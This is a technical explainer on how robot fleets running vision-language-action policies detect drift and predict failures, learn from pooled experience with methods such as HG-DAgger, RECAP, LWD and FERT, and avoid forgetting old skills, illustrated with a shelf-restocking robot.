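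Each robot also needs its own baseline. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports that in the 96-robot run, robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their episodes while robots 6 and 7 failed in most of theirs, although all were the same model. A change in the work can look like drift. For example, if a shop starts assigning its robots more glass jars, the success rate may fall even though the robots handle each product as well as before. The maker should also count interventions, because if a supervisor steps in just before each failure, the success rate can stay high while the policy gets worse.

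### Comparing what the robots observe

Success rates need labels, and they fall only after robots have dropped things. Software can avoid both problems by comparing the features that the policy computes from recent camera images with those from older images. The maximum mean discrepancy test compares two batches of features, and the Mahalanobis distance measures how far a single observation lies from the usual average, relative to the usual spread. Either could flag glossy cartons before the robot drops one.

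But unusual observations do not always lead to failure, and *VLA-FAIL* (2026) points out that some failures come from inconsistent actions with no obvious visual anomaly. Its detector therefore also checks whether the policy's successive plans agree where they overlap in time.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) simulated a visible change that did little harm and a serious one that the images didn't show. In one set of kitchen tasks, recolouring the walls raised the failure rate only slightly, from 12% to 15%. Cutting the friction of the robot's fingers to 3% of its normal value raised it to 38%, though the worn fingers looked the same in the images. The researchers chose the wall colour to be harmless and the friction level to be harmful, so the results don't show how common either case is.

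Detection can also come late. On the tasks Jadhav and colleagues used to develop their method, a maximum mean discrepancy test typically flagged the change 17 episodes after it happened. Still, a simple novelty score predicted failure best in one of their five simulated test sets, so comparing features can be useful as one signal among several.

### Predicting failure from inside the policy

A failure detector is meant to raise an alarm during an episode, while there may still be time to stop. *SAFE* (2025) describes one for VLAs, in which a small network takes the internal features from the VLA's last layer and outputs a failure score. Training requires only labeled episodes, both successful and failed, and the detector adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

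Researchers often measure how well a score separates failures from successes with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. Guessing would give 0.5. On a real robot arm with 13 tasks, *SAFE* reports 0.87 on tasks the detector had trained on and 0.64 on three held-out tasks. In simulation, the best version averaged 0.78 on held-out tasks. The paper suggests that the real tasks were more diverse, so their failures had less in common.

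The detector also needs a threshold for raising an alarm, which SAFE sets by conformal prediction. In a simple version, the maker takes the highest failure score from each of 99 successful episodes and sets the threshold at the 90th score in ascending order. The highest score from a new successful episode under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold. SAFE's threshold varies during an episode, but the reasoning is similar.

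The guarantee therefore limits false alarms in successful episodes, but it does not ensure that the detector will catch any failures or catch them early enough to help. A detector that gives every episode the same score satisfies the guarantee even though it never raises an alarm.

A 10% false-alarm rate doesn't mean that an alarm is 90% likely to be right. Among 1,000 episodes with a 97% success rate, it produces false alarms in 97 of the 970 successful episodes. If the detector catches 24 of the 30 failures, only about one alarm in five is real.

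The words "under the same conditions" matter most here because drift changes those conditions. When *SAFE* applied thresholds from familiar tasks to unseen ones, false alarms exceeded the chosen limit on three of five benchmarks.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, set a threshold that limits both false alarms and missed failures. This requires recordings of failures in which someone has marked when things went wrong. The false-alarm limit is no longer guaranteed on unseen tasks, where it held in 40% to 86% of certified runs, compared with 0% to 21% for earlier methods.

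Another approach is to prepare for drift in advance. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati et al., 2026) added episodes with distracting objects and reworded instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data. It measured F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In real-robot tests with one VLA, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54, averaged over a range of thresholds, but flagging every episode as a failure would have scored 0.73. With a second VLA, the improved detector scored 0.81, higher than the 0.77 from flagging every episode.

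### When an update breaks the detector

A detector that reads a policy's internal features can stop working when the policy is updated, because the update changes both those features and the situations the robot reaches. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Who Improves the Robot?* that recalibrating the detector requires evidence from the updated system.

Jadhav and colleagues studied this problem using 434 recorded episodes from real SO-101 arms running four vision-language-action models (VLAs). On recordings of a different task, with a policy trained for that task, the average AUROC of an unchanged failure detector fell from 0.62 to 0.54. Moving the alarm threshold cannot fix this, because failures do not reliably score higher than successes.

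The proposed solution keeps most of the detector fixed and refits its last layer after every episode, using that episode's outcome. After the experiment switched both the task and the policy, this raised AUROC to 0.66. It gave no advantage in the first ten episodes, but by episodes 21 to 30 the updated detector scored 0.71 and the unchanged one 0.51. Before the switch, the updated detector did worse, at 0.56 against 0.62. A routine fleet update would probably disturb a detector less than changing the task and policy together.

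Jadhav and colleagues adjust the alarm threshold only after successful episodes, since only those can produce false alarms. When they adjusted it after every episode in simulation, correct alarms raised the threshold too. False alarms fell to 0.5%, but the detector caught only 29% of failures, compared with 94% under the success-only rule. An operator can make the same mistake by manually raising the threshold because the robots keep interrupting staff.

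### Choosing a response

Once the maker has found drift, it can do nothing, restrict what the robots do, adapt the affected robots locally, or update the shared policy.

Doing nothing makes sense if performance has not fallen, or if the decline does less harm than fixing it would. If the success rate falls from 97% to 94%, a robot that attempts 102 episodes a day fails about three more times a day, and a fleet of 96 such robots fails about 295 more times. Whether three more failures are tolerable depends on what the robot drops, for example cartons or glass jars.

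Restricting tasks is fast and needs no training. A robot with worn pads can stop handling jars and carry on with cereal boxes until someone replaces the pads. Zhou and colleagues argue that a robot should explore in a narrower range of conditions if drift undermines the evidence for its safety, and should pause exploration if no safe trial remains. Rolling back to an earlier policy helps only if a policy update caused the problem. Zhou and colleagues also note that it cannot reverse a mechanical fault or restore lost friction.

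Updating the shared policy suits changes that affect many robots, but it is usually the slowest response because it requires new data and testing. The updated policy may also lose old skills or become less robust to changed scenes. Local adaptation can be much faster, particularly when the dynamics have changed.

### Adapting a drone to changing wind

Xing, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics*, studied local adaptation on a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. Wind changes what each motor command does, and the drone has no sensor that reports the wind. Their method predicts the drone's next state in two parts:

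next state = physics(state, action) + correction(state, action, z)

The physics part is a standard model of a rigid body in still air. A neural network supplies the correction, and z is a list of 12 numbers that represents the current hidden condition. A second network, the encoder, computes z from the last 0.4 seconds of flight (20 steps). If the drone keeps moving left of where the physics model predicts, z should represent a wind from the right, even though nobody labels the wind during training.

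The system learns in a loop:

1. The drone flies with its current policy and records its states and actions.
2. The computer trains the encoder and the correction network on all flights so far.
3. It then trains the policy in a simulator built from the learned model, drawing a random z for each simulated flight. The policy receives z as an input and learns to fly under many conditions.
4. The drone flies again with the new policy, and the encoder now estimates z from the real flight.

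Step 3 works only if random values of z correspond to realistic conditions, so training also pushes the encoder's outputs towards a standard bell-shaped distribution that the simulator can sample from.

When the wind switched to a direction that the model already covered, the drone recovered in about one second. An earlier method that fits a new correction after each change took about five seconds. The new method instead recognises a known condition without changing any parameters, so this adaptation is temporary. The loop of repeated flying and training also makes lasting improvements. In intermittent wind, it reduced the average distance from a figure-eight path from 41 cm to 9 cm. With a cut propeller, which the original simulator did not include, the error fell from 52 cm to 24 cm in two rounds and eventually to 12 cm.

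Xing and colleagues also found that the new method's errors were nearly equal to those of the earlier refitting method under small disturbances. Under large ones, the new method reduced the error from 10.5 cm to 3.6 cm when hovering and from 13.7 cm to 6.4 cm when following a path.

These results transfer only partly to the shelf robot. A motion-capture system measured the drone's position accurately, and Xing and colleagues warn that with ordinary sensors the method could mistake measurement noise for a change in dynamics. The drone also started with a good physics model, whereas a carton sliding between worn pads is harder to describe. In simulation, the method coped with changing weights when a robot arm pushed boxes or carried loads, so for now heavier cartons are a more plausible use than worn pads.

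### When local variants make sense

One shared policy can handle different conditions as long as its inputs show which condition applies. If shops in Aarhus and Copenhagen have different lamps, the difference is visible in the camera images, and the policy can respond to each. Local variants make more sense when the same inputs require different actions, as when a robot with worn pads has to squeeze harder than one with less worn pads.

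Adding the missing information is often enough. Two chains with opposite shelving rules can use the same policy if the instruction states the rule. An estimate like the drone's z could provide the missing information about hidden physical conditions. Every robot would run the same parameters but supply its own z. This keeps the benefit of pooled experience and leaves the maker with one policy to test.

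A full local variant has to learn from much less data, and it may be useless elsewhere. *Learning from Fleet Experience* trained a policy with interventions on one robot and tested it on two others. That training reduced success on the other two from 63.3% to 1.7% for stool assembly and from 15.8% to 0.8% for phone charging. The policy may have worked better on the robot that supplied the data, but the maker could not have sent it to the rest of the fleet.

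A small correction on top of a frozen shared policy is less risky. The same project tried this with RLT, a reinforcement learning method that trained on one robot and limited how far the correction could move the arms from the shared policy's choice. On two other robots, success rose from 60.0% to 75.8% on phone charging and from 79.2% to 85.0% on phone packing, but fell from 98.3% to 95.0% on flower arrangement and from 81.7% to 80.8% on stool assembly. The comparison is not exact, because RLT started from a stronger policy than the intervention training did, but it suggests keeping local changes small.

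Local monitoring is easier to justify than local policies. The detector that Jadhav and colleagues refit after each episode stores about 1 MB of data and needs about 2 milliseconds per decision on a small onboard computer, so every robot in a fleet could run its own detector while using the shared policy. But each robot would need a reliable outcome label for every episode, which a busy shop may not provide.

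## Turning pooled experience into a better shared policy

If the maker updates the shared policy, it must choose what the policy should learn from the pooled recordings. Suppose the pool contains three episodes with the dairy's glossy cartons. In the first, the robot puts the carton on the shelf. In the second, the gripper closes off centre, the carton tilts and the robot drops it. In the third, the carton also tilts, but a remote operator takes over and saves it. The policy would learn to drop cartons if it imitated all three episodes, but it would learn nothing about tilting cartons from the first alone.

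The table shows how four methods would use these recordings: HG-DAgger, RECAP, Learning while Deploying (LWD) and failure-guided experience retrieval fine-tuning (FERT).

| Recording | HG-DAgger | RECAP | LWD | FERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's correction | Copies it | Marks it as good and learns from it | Scores it by what followed | Uses corrections only to prepare the starting policy |
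| The robot's own success | Does not copy it | Marks each action as good or bad | Scores each action | Copies it, some parts more often than others |
| The robot's own failure | Does not copy it | Marks each action as good or bad | Scores each action | Searches for successes that resemble its last moments |

### HG-DAgger: copying corrections

HG-DAgger is based on DAgger, an older method that lets a partly trained policy act and records what an expert would have done in the same situations. In some versions, a weighted random choice decides at every moment whether the machine follows the expert or the policy. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that this works badly with human experts. A driver who turns the wheel and sees the car respond only some of the time experiences a lag and may start to overcorrect, which spoils the recordings.

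Their solution is the arrangement that SOP later used, in which the person decides when to take over and then has full control. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The robot runs the current policy, except when the person takes over.
2. The computer stores what the policy observed and what the person did, but only for the moments when the person had control.
3. It adds these pairs to all earlier demonstrations and corrections, and trains the next policy to predict the person's actions.

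The central formula only defines which data to add:

new data = all pairs (observation, person's action) from moments when the person had control

The training itself is ordinary imitation. In the example, the policy learns from the few seconds in which the operator saved the tilted carton.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Every policy started from 10,000 recorded driving actions, and each method then added as many as 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In the final test, the policy trained by plain imitation left the road six times and had one collision. The DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, while the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that this short test provides too little data for firm statistical conclusions.

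The method needs a person who can spot danger and react quickly, and Kelly and colleagues advise against using it where nobody can. The person may also know things the policy does not. If an operator squeezes harder because they know the pads are worn, the recording will include the harder squeeze, but its images will show no reason for it. Corrections also do little to make the robot faster. Amin and colleagues point out that taking over disrupts the robot's work, and that even experts cannot intervene with consistent quality or improve subtle features such as overall pace.

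Corrections can still greatly improve a weak policy. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, they raised average success on five tasks from 36.3% to 81.0%, and success on phone packing from 1.7% to 79.2%. This version was trained only on one-second stretches entirely under human control, excluding the start of each takeover, when operators may hesitate or move abruptly. On stool assembly, however, success fell from 80.0% with eight robots to 63.3% with 16.

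### RECAP: marking actions as good or bad

RECAP, the method Amin and colleagues used to train π\*0.6, also learns from episodes in which nobody intervened, including failures. The name stands for reinforcement learning with experience and corrections via advantage-conditioned policies.

RECAP first trains a value function to estimate how far the robot is from finishing. Every time step costs one point, a successful ending costs nothing more, and a failed ending brings a large penalty. If a robot needs 200 more steps to put a carton on the shelf, the value is −200. (The real system rescales these numbers to lie between −1 and 0.)

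The advantage of an action measures how much better things went than the value function predicted:

advantage = rewards over the next few steps + value afterwards − value before

Suppose the value is −200 and the robot carries out 50 steps. If it then has an estimated 120 steps left, the advantage is −50 − 120 + 200 = 30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of the estimate. If the carton has tilted and the robot has an estimated 210 steps left, the advantage is −50 − 210 + 200 = −60.

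One round of RECAP works as follows:

1. The robots run the current policy. People label each episode as a success or failure and may intervene.
2. The computer trains the value function on all the data collected so far for the task.
3. It calculates the advantage of each recorded action and marks the action as positive if the advantage exceeds a threshold for that task. Human corrections always count as positive.
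4. It trains the policy to predict the recorded actions, with the mark as an extra text input.
5. The robots run the new policy with the mark set to positive.

The policy therefore trains on bad actions too, but learns to associate them with the negative mark. The training objective adds up how well the policy predicts recorded actions with and without the mark. In practice, training leaves out the mark at random. An action that is more likely with a positive mark than without one tends to be better than the threshold, so prompting the policy with a positive mark shifts it towards such actions. The rule for human corrections assumes that people always correct well.

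Each round starts from the original pretrained model rather than from the previous round's policy. Amin and colleagues found that this helped prevent the policy from drifting over several rounds. Restarting also requires the maker to keep the earlier data, because the new policy has to learn the task from it again.

In a test of folding T-shirts and shorts, four robots collected 300 episodes per round without human corrections. After two rounds, they folded 50% more items per hour. Box assembly used 600 unassisted episodes and 360 with human interventions per round. The robots assembled fewer boxes per hour after the first round, but the rate had doubled by the end of the second.

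RECAP can also remove a specific mistake. In another test, a robot often folded a T-shirt with its collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 episodes, again without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. A maker could use the same approach on a known problem, such as robots dropping glossy cartons.

One weakness is that the robots explore little. They mostly try what the current policy already favours, apart from some random variation and what operators show them. If no robot or operator has tried a better way to grip a carton, marking the recorded actions cannot reveal it.

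### LWD: learning from a range of scores

Wang and colleagues wanted to train one policy on eight tasks at once and to update it while the robots worked. Some of the tasks take several minutes, and early mistakes can cause failures much later. Wang and colleagues give the example of a poor grasp near the start of making tea.

LWD uses two models to evaluate actions, a critic and a value model. The critic scores an action in a given situation. The score is roughly the chance that the episode will succeed if the robot continues with good actions. The value model predicts the whole range of scores that the critic would give to the actions recorded in similar situations in the pool.

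A range is useful because fleet data is so mixed. Suppose the pool contains ten actions from situations like the present one, and the critic gives them these scores:

0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9

The average is 0.43, which doesn't show that three of the ten actions were very promising. The highest score, 0.9, is risky to rely on because the critic may have overrated that action. LWD instead uses a quantile, which is the score at a chosen position in the sorted list. In this example, the 0.8 quantile is the eighth score, 0.8.

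This quantile enters the target that the critic learns to predict:

target = reward now + discount × quantile of the scores in the next situation

The discount is 0.9999, so it makes little difference. The quantile's position starts at 0.6 in offline training on stored data and 0.9 in online training with the working fleet, and LWD lowers it when the value model is uncertain and the scores are widely spread. For the ten scores above, the position would be roughly 0.5 offline and 0.8 online, which gives values of 0.3 and 0.8. The estimates are therefore cautious when LWD has only old recordings and more optimistic when robots can try out its choices.

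The policy plans about one second of movement at a time, so each target normally carries information back by one second. A five-minute episode contains about 300 of these steps, so information about a success at the end takes many updates to reach the beginning. For long tasks, offline training speeds this up by using targets that span ten steps. Online training goes back to one step, because a longer span might start with the policy in control and end with a human operator in control.

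The next step is to use the critic's scores to improve the policy. The critic's gradient shows how to adjust an action to raise its score, for example by moving the gripper slightly left. But the policy produces each action by refining random numbers over several steps. Sending the gradient back through all those steps takes a lot of computation and can make training unstable.

LWD avoids this with a technique called Q-learning with adjoint matching:

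1. A frozen copy of the imitation-trained policy generates an action, and the computer stores every refinement step.
2. The computer calculates the critic's gradient for the finished action.
3. It works backwards along the stored steps to find a small correction for each one.
4. The new policy learns to reproduce the frozen copy's step plus the correction.

Each refinement step now has its own numerical target, so the policy can learn it by ordinary regression, that is, by reducing the difference between its output and the target. The overall aim is a policy in which

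new probability of an action ∝ old probability × exp(score / 2)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". If two grips were equally likely before and score 0.9 and 0.3, their new probabilities are about 57% and 43%. The better grip becomes more likely, but the policy stays fairly close to the one learned from demonstrations.

### What LWD achieved in four hours

Wang and colleagues began with 652.5 hours of stored data, just over half of it from successful demonstrations. The rest came from earlier policies and from operators who explored how the tasks could go wrong. After offline training on this data, 16 two-armed robots worked for four hours and added about 60 robot-hours of experience. Four robots restocked groceries in four settings, while the other twelve made tea, juice and cocktails and packed shoes.

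| Method | Four restocking tasks | Four long tasks | Tea alone | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| LWD, offline training only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| LWD, offline and online training | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The restocking scores are success rates, but the long-task scores are averages of the points evaluators gave each step: 1 if it went well, 0.5 if it had a small flaw or needed one retry, and 0 if it failed. A robot that completes six steps perfectly and fails the seventh scores 0.86, even though the customer may get no tea. The overall score of 0.95 therefore does not mean that 95% of episodes succeeded.

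HG-DAgger's average score rose from 0.76 to 0.85, but its tea-making score fell from 0.64 to 0.60. The results table gives no trial counts, so this small fall may be due to chance, but HG-DAgger clearly did not improve tea making the way it improved restocking. Wang and colleagues suggest that operators correct the robot inconsistently and show it too few of the situations that can arise.

HG-DAgger, the simpler method, may be good enough for the shelf robot. On ordinary shelf restocking, HG-DAgger and LWD both scored 1.00, while imitation of demonstrations scored 0.70. LWD's advantage appears mainly in tasks that take several minutes.

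The comparison between LWD before and after online training is the most informative because the method stays the same. The long-task score rose from 0.79 to 0.91, although the fleet added less than a tenth of the hours of data already in the offline store. The extra training, rather than the new data, may account for some of this gain. When the researchers had LWD evaluate experience with a single number instead of a range of scores, online training raised the long-task score only from 0.72 to 0.78. Fresh experience therefore helped much more when LWD evaluated it with a range of scores.

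The comparison with the rival methods is less even. LWD's offline training used about 316 hours of earlier attempts and deliberate failures as well as the demonstrations. HG-DAgger received the demonstrations and about 60 new robot-hours. RECAP received the demonstrations and two new rounds of about 60 robot-hours each. It can learn from failures, but it did not receive the 316 hours of earlier data. The researchers also ran RECAP with one advantage threshold for all eight tasks, while Amin and colleagues set a separate one for each task. RECAP might have done better with the same data as LWD and its original settings.

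### FERT: using failures to choose which successes to practise

*Learning from Fleet Experience* used a method called FERT after the stage with human corrections. FERT copies only the robots' own actions from successful episodes, and it needs no critic or value function. Because these actions come from recent versions of the same policy, copying them may disturb other skills less than copying a person would.

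Copying all successes equally would spend much of the training on things that the robots already do well. FERT uses failures to direct the practice:

1. The robots work without interventions, and an operator labels each episode as a success or failure. Successes go into a shared store, which drops the oldest ones when it is full.
2. When an episode fails, the computer takes up to three seconds of it, ending a third of a second before the recorded end. The gap leaves out some of what happened after the mistake.
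3. It searches the successful episodes for stretches in which the camera images and joint positions look most similar. A stretch can match even if the successful robot took up to twice as long over it.
4. It selects the ten best matches, adds a second before and after each, and raises the priority of the actions in them.
5. The policy trains on successful actions, with high-priority ones coming up more often.

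If a robot drops a glossy carton in Aarhus, the search may find a robot in Copenhagen that held a carton in almost the same position and then placed it correctly. The policy is then trained to imitate the Copenhagen robot's movements, never the failed ones.

Every training example is a one-second sequence of actions, and two formulas control how often it comes up:

new priority = 0.88 × old priority + share of the example that lies inside a match

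chance of selection = priority / sum of all priorities

A new example starts with a priority of 0.5. If it lies entirely inside a match, its priority rises to 0.88 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.44. The priority of an example outside every match falls to 0.44, so the matched example is more than three times as likely to be sampled. After ten failures without a match, a new example's priority falls from 0.5 to 0.14. Training therefore focuses on what has recently gone wrong and gradually shifts away when those failures stop.

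The paper also gives a mathematical argument for the method. Training a policy to copy its own successes makes successful actions more likely, so a small enough update should raise the success rate. In a simplified task with separate stages, the initial benefit of practising a stage grows with the square of its failure rate, so practising a stage that fails 20% of the time initially helps four times as much as practising one that fails 10% of the time. This supports practising the weak stages more.

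The proof covers one very small update on fresh data, whereas real training makes many updates on a mixture of older and newer episodes. In real training, imitating successful episodes can make a policy worse. With 16 robots on phone packing, the starting policy succeeded in 79.2% of tests and the full method in 86.7%. When the researchers switched off the failure-guided search and sampled successes evenly, the success rate was 64.2%.

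Other settings also mattered. Without the extra second before and after each match, success fell to 57.5%, probably because the matched stretch resembles the lead-up to a failure, while the movement that avoids the failure comes just afterwards. When priorities faded faster, with a setting of 0.8 instead of 0.88, success was 70.8%. Four of the six variants tested ended up below the starting policy. A maker would probably have to tune these settings for its own tasks, and careless tuning could undo earlier progress.

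### How FERT performed on five tasks

The researchers tested each policy 120 times per task, on two robots that had supplied no training data. The table compares FERT, trained with the largest fleet for each task, with its starting policy and three alternatives. RLT is the single-robot method that makes small corrections to a frozen policy. The last column gives the average for six people who steered the robots remotely.

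| Task | Starting policy | FERT (robots used) | RLT | RECAP | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arrangement | 98.3% | 99.2% (16) | 95.0% | 95.0% | 90.8% |
| Clothes folding | 85.8% | 98.3% (16) | 88.3% | 91.7% | 82.5% |
| Phone charging | 60.0% | 97.5% (16) | 75.8% | 82.5% | 71.7% |
| Stool assembly | 81.7% | 93.3% (32) | 80.8% | 85.0% | 83.3% |
| Phone packing | 79.2% | 98.3% (96) | 85.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
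| Average | 81.0% | 97.3% | 85.0% | 85.8% | 80.7% |

On phone packing, FERT reduced the number of failures from 25 to 2 in 120 attempts. Two failures are too few to determine the failure rate precisely, but a standard calculation gives a range of about 0.5% to 6%. A robot that packs 100 phones a day might therefore fail anywhere from once every two days to six times a day.

The policies beat the average human operator, but individual operators' success rates at packing phones ranged from 25% to 95%. The operators also worked through a robot's arms and cameras, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a person would pack a phone by hand.

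FERT outperformed RECAP partly because it had more data. For phone packing, RECAP used data from the earlier intervention stage plus 458 new episodes, while FERT had 9,834 episodes from the 96-robot fleet. RECAP also ran for only one round in this comparison, although the original method can repeat the process and took two rounds to improve box assembly. RLT learned phone packing from about 40 episodes on one robot.

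The comparison is somewhat fairer with smaller fleets. With eight robots, FERT reached 70.8% on phone packing and 75.0% on stool assembly, below RECAP on both. On phone charging, however, FERT reached 90.0% with only four robots, compared with RECAP's 82.5%. FERT may need more data on some tasks, but it does not need further human corrections, which RECAP and RLT continued to use in these tests.

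### More robots, or more data?

*Learning from Fleet Experience* also reports FERT's results for each fleet size. A dash means that the researchers did not test that combination.

| Task | Start | 2 robots | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arrangement | 98.3% | – | 96.7% | 99.2% | 99.2% | – | – | – |
| Clothes folding | 85.8% | – | 83.3% | 94.2% | 98.3% | – | – | – |
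| Phone charging | 60.0% | 40.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 97.5% | – | – | – |
| Stool assembly | 81.7% | – | – | 75.0% | 92.5% | 93.3% | – | – |
| Phone packing | 79.2% | – | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

Success generally rose with fleet size, but the smallest fleet in every row ended up below the starting policy. The drops for flowers and clothes are small enough to be chance, but the others are more worrying. With four robots, success on phone packing fell to 50.8%, a worse decline than those with eight robots mentioned earlier.

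Each robot collected data for the same time, so 96 robots supplied about six times as much experience as 16. The experiment did not test whether 16 robots could catch up by working six times as long, so it doesn't show that a maker needs many robots. More robots may bring useful variety, because each has its own calibration and workstation, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of having more data. This matters to a small supermarket chain, which could wait longer for an update much more easily than buy 80 more robots.

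### From staged workstations to a shop

No study compares LWD and FERT directly. They started from different pretrained models and used different tasks and scoring rules, so FERT's score of 97.3% and LWD's 95% don't show that FERT is the better method. Each team also adapted and ran the rival methods itself, and each found that its own method performed best. An independent test with equal data could well change the rankings.

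AgiBot made the robots in both studies, and its researchers took part in both. FERT's tests on unused robots show that a policy can transfer to other units of the same model, but not that it would work on another maker's arms. RECAP, which comes from a different team and used different robots, provides some evidence that a policy can improve from its own attempts, including on boxes that a factory uses for packaging.

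The robots mostly worked at prepared stations, where people reset the scene and judged the outcome. FERT, RECAP and LWD still need a success label for every episode. HG-DAgger can work without these labels if someone watches the robot and takes over when necessary.

LWD's online run lasted four hours, and FERT's runs lasted seven to eight. That is long enough for a policy to improve at a fixed set of tasks, but too short to include new packaging, new lamps or worn pads. The experiments are therefore good evidence that fleets can correct a policy's weaknesses, but much weaker evidence that they can keep up with a workplace that changes over a year.

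Wang and colleagues improved one policy on all eight tasks together, but FERT trained a separate policy for each task, so its results don't show whether learning to pack phones better would have made the same robot worse at folding clothes.

The training signals don't reward gentle behaviour either. LWD gives a reward of 1 for a carton on the right shelf, even if the arm brushed against a shopper on the way. RECAP penalises every time step, which favours faster work. Operators can stop an episode and label it a failure if the robot does something dangerous, but they may not notice a near miss. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that LWD does not explicitly model execution safety, so a higher success score is not evidence that an updated robot is safer.

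## Learning new tasks without losing old ones

The shelf robot's maker now has recordings of glossy cartons and several ways to train the robot on them. If the next update uses only those recordings, the robot may get better at handling cartons and worse at handling glass jars. How much worse depends on the training method, whether the maker mixes in old recordings, and the test conditions.

### Why new training overwrites old skills

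At each training step, the computer calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the error on the current examples. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces this error. If the examples contain no jars, the calculation doesn't include how the changes affect performance on jars.

A policy might set grip force to s + j for jars and s + c for cartons, where s is shared between the two tasks. At first s is 2 and the others are 0, so the robot grips everything with a force of 2. This is right for jars, but glossy cartons need 4. Training on cartons alone raises s and c equally, because both affect cartons equally, and ends at s = 3 and c = 1. The robot now grips cartons correctly, but it grips jars with a force of 3 and may crack them.

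Raising only c would have worked for both products. Training on cartons alone does not favour that solution, because others work just as well for cartons. If the examples also include jars, the values settle at about s = 2.67, j = −0.67 and c = 1.33, which gives 2 for jars and 4 for cartons.

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, use a standard approximation for the damage in a real network:

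increase in error on old tasks ≈ ½ × Δᵀ F Δ

Δ is the list of parameter changes, and F describes how sensitive the old tasks are to them. A large change does little harm if the old tasks are insensitive to it, and a large model can change in more ways without harming them. Hu and colleagues measured how much new training changed the parameters the old tasks are sensitive to, on a scale from 0 to 1. They found 0.02 for a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters and 0.16 for a network with 12 million.

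### Measuring the loss

Researchers usually train a policy on one task after another and retest all earlier tasks after each stage. Suppose the shelf robot learns jars, then cartons, then bottles, with these success rates:

| Tested after learning | Jars | Cartons | Bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jars | 0.90 | – | – |
| Cartons | 0.70 | 0.80 | – |
| Bottles | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Negative backward transfer (NBT) is the average fall in success on a task after later tasks are learned:

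NBT of one task = average of (success just after learning it − success at each later test)

NBT = average over all tasks

For jars, the falls are 0.20 and 0.40, which average 0.30. For cartons, the only fall is 0.20. No task comes after bottles, so bottles count as 0. The NBT is (0.30 + 0.20 + 0) / 3, or about 0.17. An NBT of zero means no forgetting, and a negative NBT means that old tasks improved.

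The formula varies between papers. Hu and colleagues compare only the final policy's score with the earlier score on every task except the last. For the same robot, their formula gives (0.40 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.30, nearly twice the previous figure.

A policy that learns little has little to forget, so the drop in its success rate can make it look better at retaining tasks than it is. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, by Liu, Kim and colleagues, gives an example. With almost no stored data, the pretrained VLA GR00T N1.5 had a negative backward transfer (NBT), which measures the drop in success rate on earlier tasks, of 0.77 on one set of tasks, while a small network trained from scratch had only 0.34. But GR00T had first reached a success rate of 0.85 and the small network only 0.37, so both lost nearly everything they had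 learned. Dividing each drop by the success rate just after learning corrects for this, because complete forgetting then always counts as 1.

Those tasks came from LIBERO, the simulated benchmark that most of the evidence on forgetting in VLAs comes from. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks for a robot arm. In Spatial, the arm picks up a bowl from different places. In Object, it puts different groceries in a basket. In Goal, the scene stays the same and the task changes. LIBERO-10 mixes longer tasks in varied scenes, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door.

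### Remedies and what they cost

Experience replay mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into training on new ones. Liu, Kim and colleagues stored 1,000 recorded moments per task, about 20% of the data, and drew half the training examples from this store. Across the four suites, average NBT was −0.02 for the VLA Pi0 and 0.03 for GR00T, compared with 0.13 to 0.25 for three small networks trained from scratch.

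A smaller store prevented less forgetting. With 100 moments per task, or about 2%, NBT on the three easier suites averaged 0.12 for Pi0 and 0.18 for GR00T. On LIBERO-10, GR00T's NBT was 0.53. The paper describes forgetting with a store this size as often zero, but the lowest average in its tables is 0.04. Replay also requires the maker to keep old recordings, which is awkward if they show the inside of someone's home.

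Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs no old recordings during the update. After each task, the computer estimates how important every parameter was to it, and later training penalises changes to the important ones:

training error = error on the new task + λ × Σ importance × (new value − old value)²

The sum Σ runs over all parameters, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the grip example, s matters for jars and c does not, so EWC would raise only c. EWC worked much less well on real VLAs. On the Object suite, it reduced Pi0's NBT from 0.70 to 0.61, but GR00T's NBT rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77, and its success just after learning fell from 0.96 to 0.83. One likely reason is that EWC scores each parameter separately, although a network's behaviour depends on how parameters combine. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Constraints for Continual Vision-Language-Action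 Alignment*, also argue that the penalty is too rigid for a model that has to keep adjusting how it connects words, images and actions.

The maker can avoid interference by giving each task its own added parameters and switching them on only for that task, which makes NBT zero by design. However, practice with cartons then cannot help with bottles, and the number of parameters grows with every task. The robot also has to know which set to use. That is easy if the instruction names the task, but harder when the change is something instructions don't mention, such as new lamps in the shop.

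Weight merging keeps only part of each update. If training moves a parameter from 1.0 to 1.4, the maker might install 1.2. In the grip example, keeping half of the carton update would give a force of 3 for cartons and 2.5 for jars, so both would be wrong. Real networks are more complex, but the compromise can hurt their performance too, as Hu and colleagues' results below show.
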